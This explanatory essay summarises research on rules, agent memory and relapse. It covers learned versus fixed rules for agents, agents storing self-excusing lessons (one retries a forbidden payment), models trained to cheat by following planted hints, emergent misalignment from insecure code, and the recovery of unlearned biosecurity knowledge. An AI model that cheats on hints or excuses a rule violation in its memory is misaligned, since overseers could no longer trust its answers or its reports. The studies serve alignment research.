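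### Fixed rules and learned rules

A fixed limit prevents an agent from ever trying the dangerous action, but it cannot adapt when it is wrong. *Alignment by Socialization* (Brennan, Lo and Zhao, 2026) compares fixed rules with learned ones in a model where many copies of an agent choose between completing a task and following a rule of conduct. For each choice, people reward one of the two actions, the same one for every copy, and only the copies that took it produce new copies. The researchers call learning *socialisation* when people's judgements determine the rewards.

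Take an assistant that should never share a certain document. If it starts out equally likely to share the document or withhold it, and people reward withholding every time, its probability of sharing after n occasions is

1/(n + 2)

The assistant's chance of a violation on each occasion keeps falling but never reaches zero. Its chance of getting through 139 occasions without a violation is ½ × ⅔ × ¾ × … × 139/140, which is 1 in 140. On average, it breaks the rule 4.5 times over those occasions. If the first violation does irreversible harm, the assistant's later improvement comes too late to prevent it.

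A designer can instead give the assistant a strong initial bias, as if it had already seen 10,000 occasions that favoured the rule, or forbid sharing outright. The table compares the three choices over 139 occasions. The last column shows the results when the designer is mistaken and people reward sharing 5 per cent of the time.

| How the agent gets the rule | Average violations per agent, if the rule is right | Chance that none of 100 copies breaks it, if the rule is right | Chance that a group of 100 copies survives, if the rule is sometimes wrong |
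|---|---|---|---|
| Learns it from scratch | 4.5 | Under 0.01% | 92% |
| Learns it with a strong initial bias | 0.014 | 25% | 0.1% |
| Has a fixed prohibition | 0 | 100% | 0.1% |

When a single violation would be fatal, a strong bias against it is almost enough for one agent but not for a hundred, because any of them could commit it. Only a prohibition removes the risk, and it fails if the designer has misjudged the rule.

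The last column makes prohibitions look worse than they usually are, because a copy that wrongly refuses in the model leaves no successors, while a real assistant may only annoy a customer. Brennan and colleagues show that if the penalty for refusing is smaller, always obeying a rule can be best even when the rule is occasionally wrong. Their agents also cannot ask anyone for advice, though asking would often be better than either action.

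Later training can undo a learned rule. Suppose an agent has had 100 experiences in favour of the rule and then enters a training environment that rewards only finishing the task. The agent will break the rule at least half the time after another 100 experiences, but its first violation will probably come within 12. After 1,000 experiences in favour, these figures become 1,000 and 37, so ten times as much training in favour of the rule delays the first violation only about threefold.

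These figures apply to an agent that never forgets. If each new experience instead moves the agent's estimate a tenth of the way towards the latest reward, seven experiences are enough to reverse the rule, however long the earlier training lasted. Small neural networks that predicted which action people would reward behaved similarly. A network that kept training on its whole history broke the rule only 12 per cent of the time after about 21 task-only experiences per situation, while networks that trained only on the newest experience broke it more than 97 per cent of the time after 3.5. Old experience protected the rule, much as keeping the original data protects models that train on their own output, but it also makes an agent slower to adapt when people's judgements really change. Nobody has yet run the test that Brennan and colleagues propose for language models.

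### Checking lessons before an agent stores them

Designers can't write every useful lesson in advance, so an agent with a memory has to write many of its own. *Beyond Self-Reflection* (Zhu, Qi and colleagues, 2026) describes the *self-confirmation trap*, in which an agent makes a mistake during a task and then stores a lesson that endorses or excuses it. In the paper's example, an agent tries to pay for a reservation change with a travel certificate, which the rules forbid. When the payment fails, the agent decides that it took the steps in the wrong order, and stores advice to reorder them and try again.

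The agent in this example has seen evidence against its belief but misread it, unlike the person who never opens a blue package. An accurate note about a failure is not a trap, and neither is an error the agent first makes when writing the lesson.

Zhu and colleagues' remedy, Execute–Distill–Verify, has three steps. First, two agents built on different language models each attempt a task twice, without communicating. Next, a third model compares the four attempts with the rules and the feedback, and proposes one to three lessons. Finally, the first two agents vote separately on each lesson, and the system stores it only if both approve.

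Three people then judged lessons from simulated retail customer service, without knowing which method had produced them.

| How the system produced its lessons | Share of stored lessons that were traps |
|---|---|
| One agent reflects on a single attempt | 22% |
| One agent judges whether its attempt succeeded, then draws lessons | 16% |
| One model compares four of its own attempts | 11% |
| Execute–Distill–Verify | 5% |

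Zhu and colleagues do not report how many lessons each method stored, so a lower share of traps does not necessarily mean fewer traps in total.

The vote rejected 88 per cent of the wrong lessons but kept only 82 per cent of the correct ones. Of every 100 lessons proposed, 80 were correct. One reviewer alone would have accepted 72 correct lessons and 8 wrong ones, while the two together accepted about 66 correct and 2 wrong. The second vote therefore removed about one correct lesson for each wrong one, which is worthwhile if a wrong lesson does more harm than a correct one does good.

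A second reviewer helps only if it catches wrong lessons that the first misses. The two reviewers, which were different models, missed 40 and 32 per cent of the wrong lessons. If their errors were independent, about 13 per cent (0.40 × 0.32) would get past both. The actual figure was 12 per cent, so their errors were nearly independent here, though they might overlap more on other tasks. Neither reviewer tested a lesson by trying it out.

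The lessons also helped with new tasks. Across three kinds of customer service, an agent that used them succeeded 85.1 per cent of the time, compared with 81.1 per cent for the method that compares one model's own attempts and 76.4 per cent without memory. In the retail tests, building the memory required processing 85 per cent more text than simple reflection.

To test the effect of a stored bad lesson, the researchers chose new tasks on which the agent retrieved one. They ran 60 attempts with the lesson in place, 60 with it removed and 60 with it corrected.

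| Memory | Agent repeated the error | Agent completed the task |
|---|---|---|
| Bad lesson kept | 50% | 40% |
| Bad lesson removed | 30% | 55% |
| Bad lesson corrected | 20% | 65% |

Deleting a false note had also helped Eko's Agent 7. But the agent in this study still made the same mistake in 30 per cent of attempts without the note, perhaps because the task makes it likely. Correction worked better than deletion, but it requires somebody who knows the right answer. The researchers chose cases in which a trap had already appeared, so the results don't show how much damage traps do on average.

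### Keeping a falsehood out of the record

If a false belief gets past every check, it may still be possible to stop the actions it leads to. Marsden, Collecutt and Marsden (2026), in *Where Reliability Lives*, built a simulated mining settlement in which five agents draw water, dig ore and haul it. A separate program compares every attempted action with the true state of the simulated world and enters only valid actions in a permanent shared record.

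The researchers told all five agents about a batch of ore that had never existed. When the agents trusted the source, they tried to act on the claim about 900 times per run. The outcome was much the same when they accepted the claim without checking whether they trusted the source. The program refused all 5,455 attempts, so the false claim never entered the shared history, but the agents kept believing it all week. When the agents distrusted the source, they rejected the claim and lost nothing.

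The agents persisted because they were simple programs that could not learn from a refusal. In a related test, they tried about 40 times per run to use something that another agent had reserved, while agents built on a language model tried one to three times and stopped. Each condition had only three runs. The checking program also had perfect knowledge of the simulated world, which no real institution has of its own world.

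Distrust did no harm here because the source's only claim was false, but an agent that rejects everything from a source also loses any true information it provides. Marsden and colleagues measured this loss in another experiment, in which saboteurs cut the supports of mine walls at night and a tribunal program had to explain the collapses. When the tribunal could use the inhabitants' beliefs but had no physical evidence, it blamed innocent inhabitants in 60 of 102 cases. When it ignored their beliefs, it blamed nobody. After the researchers gave the inhabitants truthful eyewitnesses, the tribunal that used beliefs named the real culprit in 16 of 107 cases and never named the wrong person on an eyewitness's evidence. The tribunal that ignored beliefs still solved no cases.

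Better records also reduced false blame. Examiners looked closely for tool marks only when a collapse was a surprise, and a warning that a wall was failing made its collapse look expected. The researchers kept the previous reading alongside each warning, and examiners then looked more closely if a wall had gone from sound to failing overnight. False accusations fell from 44 to 4 in 107 cases, and the number of unsolved cases did not rise.

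### Independent evidence in groups

A group can keep much of the benefit of sharing if its members first gather some evidence separately. In the cascade model, where each private signal is right two times in three, people late in the queue are right about 71 per cent of the time. If the first eleven people choose without seeing one another's choices, they make an average of 0.4 more mistakes in total than if each had seen the earlier choices. But the majority of the eleven is right 88 per cent of the time, and everyone after them can follow it. The extra mistakes are worth accepting if many people will face the same choice later, but not if the group has only eleven members.

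Fewer links can also protect a group from acting on the same bad luck, as in Zollman's simulated networks. The ten greedy learners who pool their results have about a 6 per cent chance of giving up the better option together. If they split into two groups of five, each group has about a 19 per cent chance of giving it up, but the chance that both do is only about 4 per cent. The split therefore makes it less likely that everybody loses the better option, provided that the groups compare results later. Until they do, each learner is about three times as likely to be stuck with the worse option.

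Separating learners makes most sense when a shared mistake would be hard to reverse. Fast communication may be better when people can easily test what they hear, as in Mason and Watts's experiment, where participants searched for high-scoring points.

### Why old responses return

Undoing an error can be harder than preventing it. A rat that has learned that a tone means food gradually stops responding if the tone keeps sounding without food, which psychologists call *extinction*. Under the simple value rule, extinction would erase what the rat had learned. With a step size of ½, a value of 1 falls below 0.001 after ten tones without food.

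The psychologist Mark Bouton showed that much of the original learning survives. If a rat learns a response in one cage and loses it in another, it tends to respond again when it returns to the first, an effect called *renewal*. The response can also return because the animal gets the reward again, as when Skinner's hopping pigeon went back to hopping once the feedings resumed. It can even return simply because time has passed, which Pavlov had noticed in dogs.

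On Bouton's account, extinction gives the tone a second meaning without deleting the first. The animal uses the place and time to tell which meaning applies, and it treats the second more like an exception that holds where and when it was learned. Similarly, in Redish's model of gambling, a gambler who blames a loss on a different situation keeps the old value intact.

Renewal, the return of a learned response outside the place where it was extinguished, helps explain why people relapse after treatment. Someone who stops taking a drug in a clinic has learned not to take it there, away from the usual people and cues. Old places and friends at home can bring the earlier response back, so a long spell without drugs in a clinic is weaker evidence of recovery than the same spell at home. Practising abstinence in several places, including those where the person used to take the drug, may help the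 new learning carry over, but it also exposes the person to temptation. Renewal cannot be the whole explanation, because a sensitised response to drug cues could also cause relapse years later.

### Behaviour that returns after training

Behaviour that developers have trained out of a language model can also return. He, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably*, gave models bad habits and then tried to remove them. They trained some models to cheat on multiple-choice questions by following a planted hint, such as a claim that a senior researcher had given a certain answer. They trained others on insecure code to produce emergent misalignment.

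In the cheating version of the model GPT-OSS-20B, the hint changed 70.3 per cent of correct answers to the planted wrong one. Training on properly reasoned answers reduced this to 5.9 per cent, below the original model's 26.1 per cent. The researchers then trained the repaired models further, either on the examples that had caused the bad habit or on 6,000 harmless reasoning problems. They report that the repair was often shallow and easy to reverse.

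The PEARL method builds on earlier evidence that ordinary safety training mostly changes the first few words of a reply. A model can learn to start well without learning to recover from a bad start, just as a program trained only on expert driving never sees what to do after a swerve. PEARL therefore starts some practice attempts partway through a bad answer and rewards the model for recovering. It cut the cheating rate to 2.0 per cent and, in most tests, made the bad behaviour less likely to return than other methods did. But when a smaller model, Qwen3-4B, had learned to cheat, ordinary training on good answers held up better against heavy retraining on the bad examples. Such training may therefore be enough when developers know exactly what triggers the behaviour.

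Cruder methods can destroy useful abilities along with the bad habit. He and colleagues also tried *gradient ascent*, which pushes a model away from the bad examples. It reduced Qwen3-4B's cheating rate to 0.6 per cent, but the model then answered fewer than 1 per cent of the hinted questions correctly.

Developers may also accidentally revive unsafe behaviour in a model that had been safe when they adapt it to a new task, as *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting* (2025) describes. Mixing in safety examples can help, but too many make the model start refusing harmless requests.

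Researchers have found the same weakness in *unlearning*, which aims to remove particular knowledge from a model. According to *BLUR* (2025), models that had unlearned material on biosecurity regained some of it after training on harmless, general-purpose data. They regained more when the new data overlapped with what they had unlearned. The models could hardly have learned biosecurity from the general-purpose data alone, so some of the knowledge had probably remained in their weights.

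*Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) recovered some of the lost knowledge without retraining. The researchers measured how unlearning had changed a model's internal activity on English questions, then used the difference to steer the model back. This also restored some answers in other languages, particularly Chinese, which suggests that the unlearning had partly suppressed the knowledge without erasing it.

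A developer who uses only prompts to test whether a model has forgotten something might wrongly conclude that the knowledge is gone for good. In *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (2025), various prompting tricks failed to restore what one model had lost, but the paper treats the loss as reversible through further training.

*Layered Unlearning for Adversarial Relearning* (Qian, Suriyakumar and colleagues, 2025) tested the idea that training of this kind adds shallow mechanisms that suppress a response only in certain contexts. That idea closely resembles Bouton's account of extinction, although similar behaviour doesn't establish that rats and language models work in the same way. The paper's method removes knowledge in stages, unlearning more each time while deliberately keeping the rest, so that relearning one part is less likely to bring back the whole. It made several unlearning methods harder,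 but not impossible, to reverse. The surest remedy is to train a new model without the unwanted material, which is far more expensive than deleting a note from an agent's memory.
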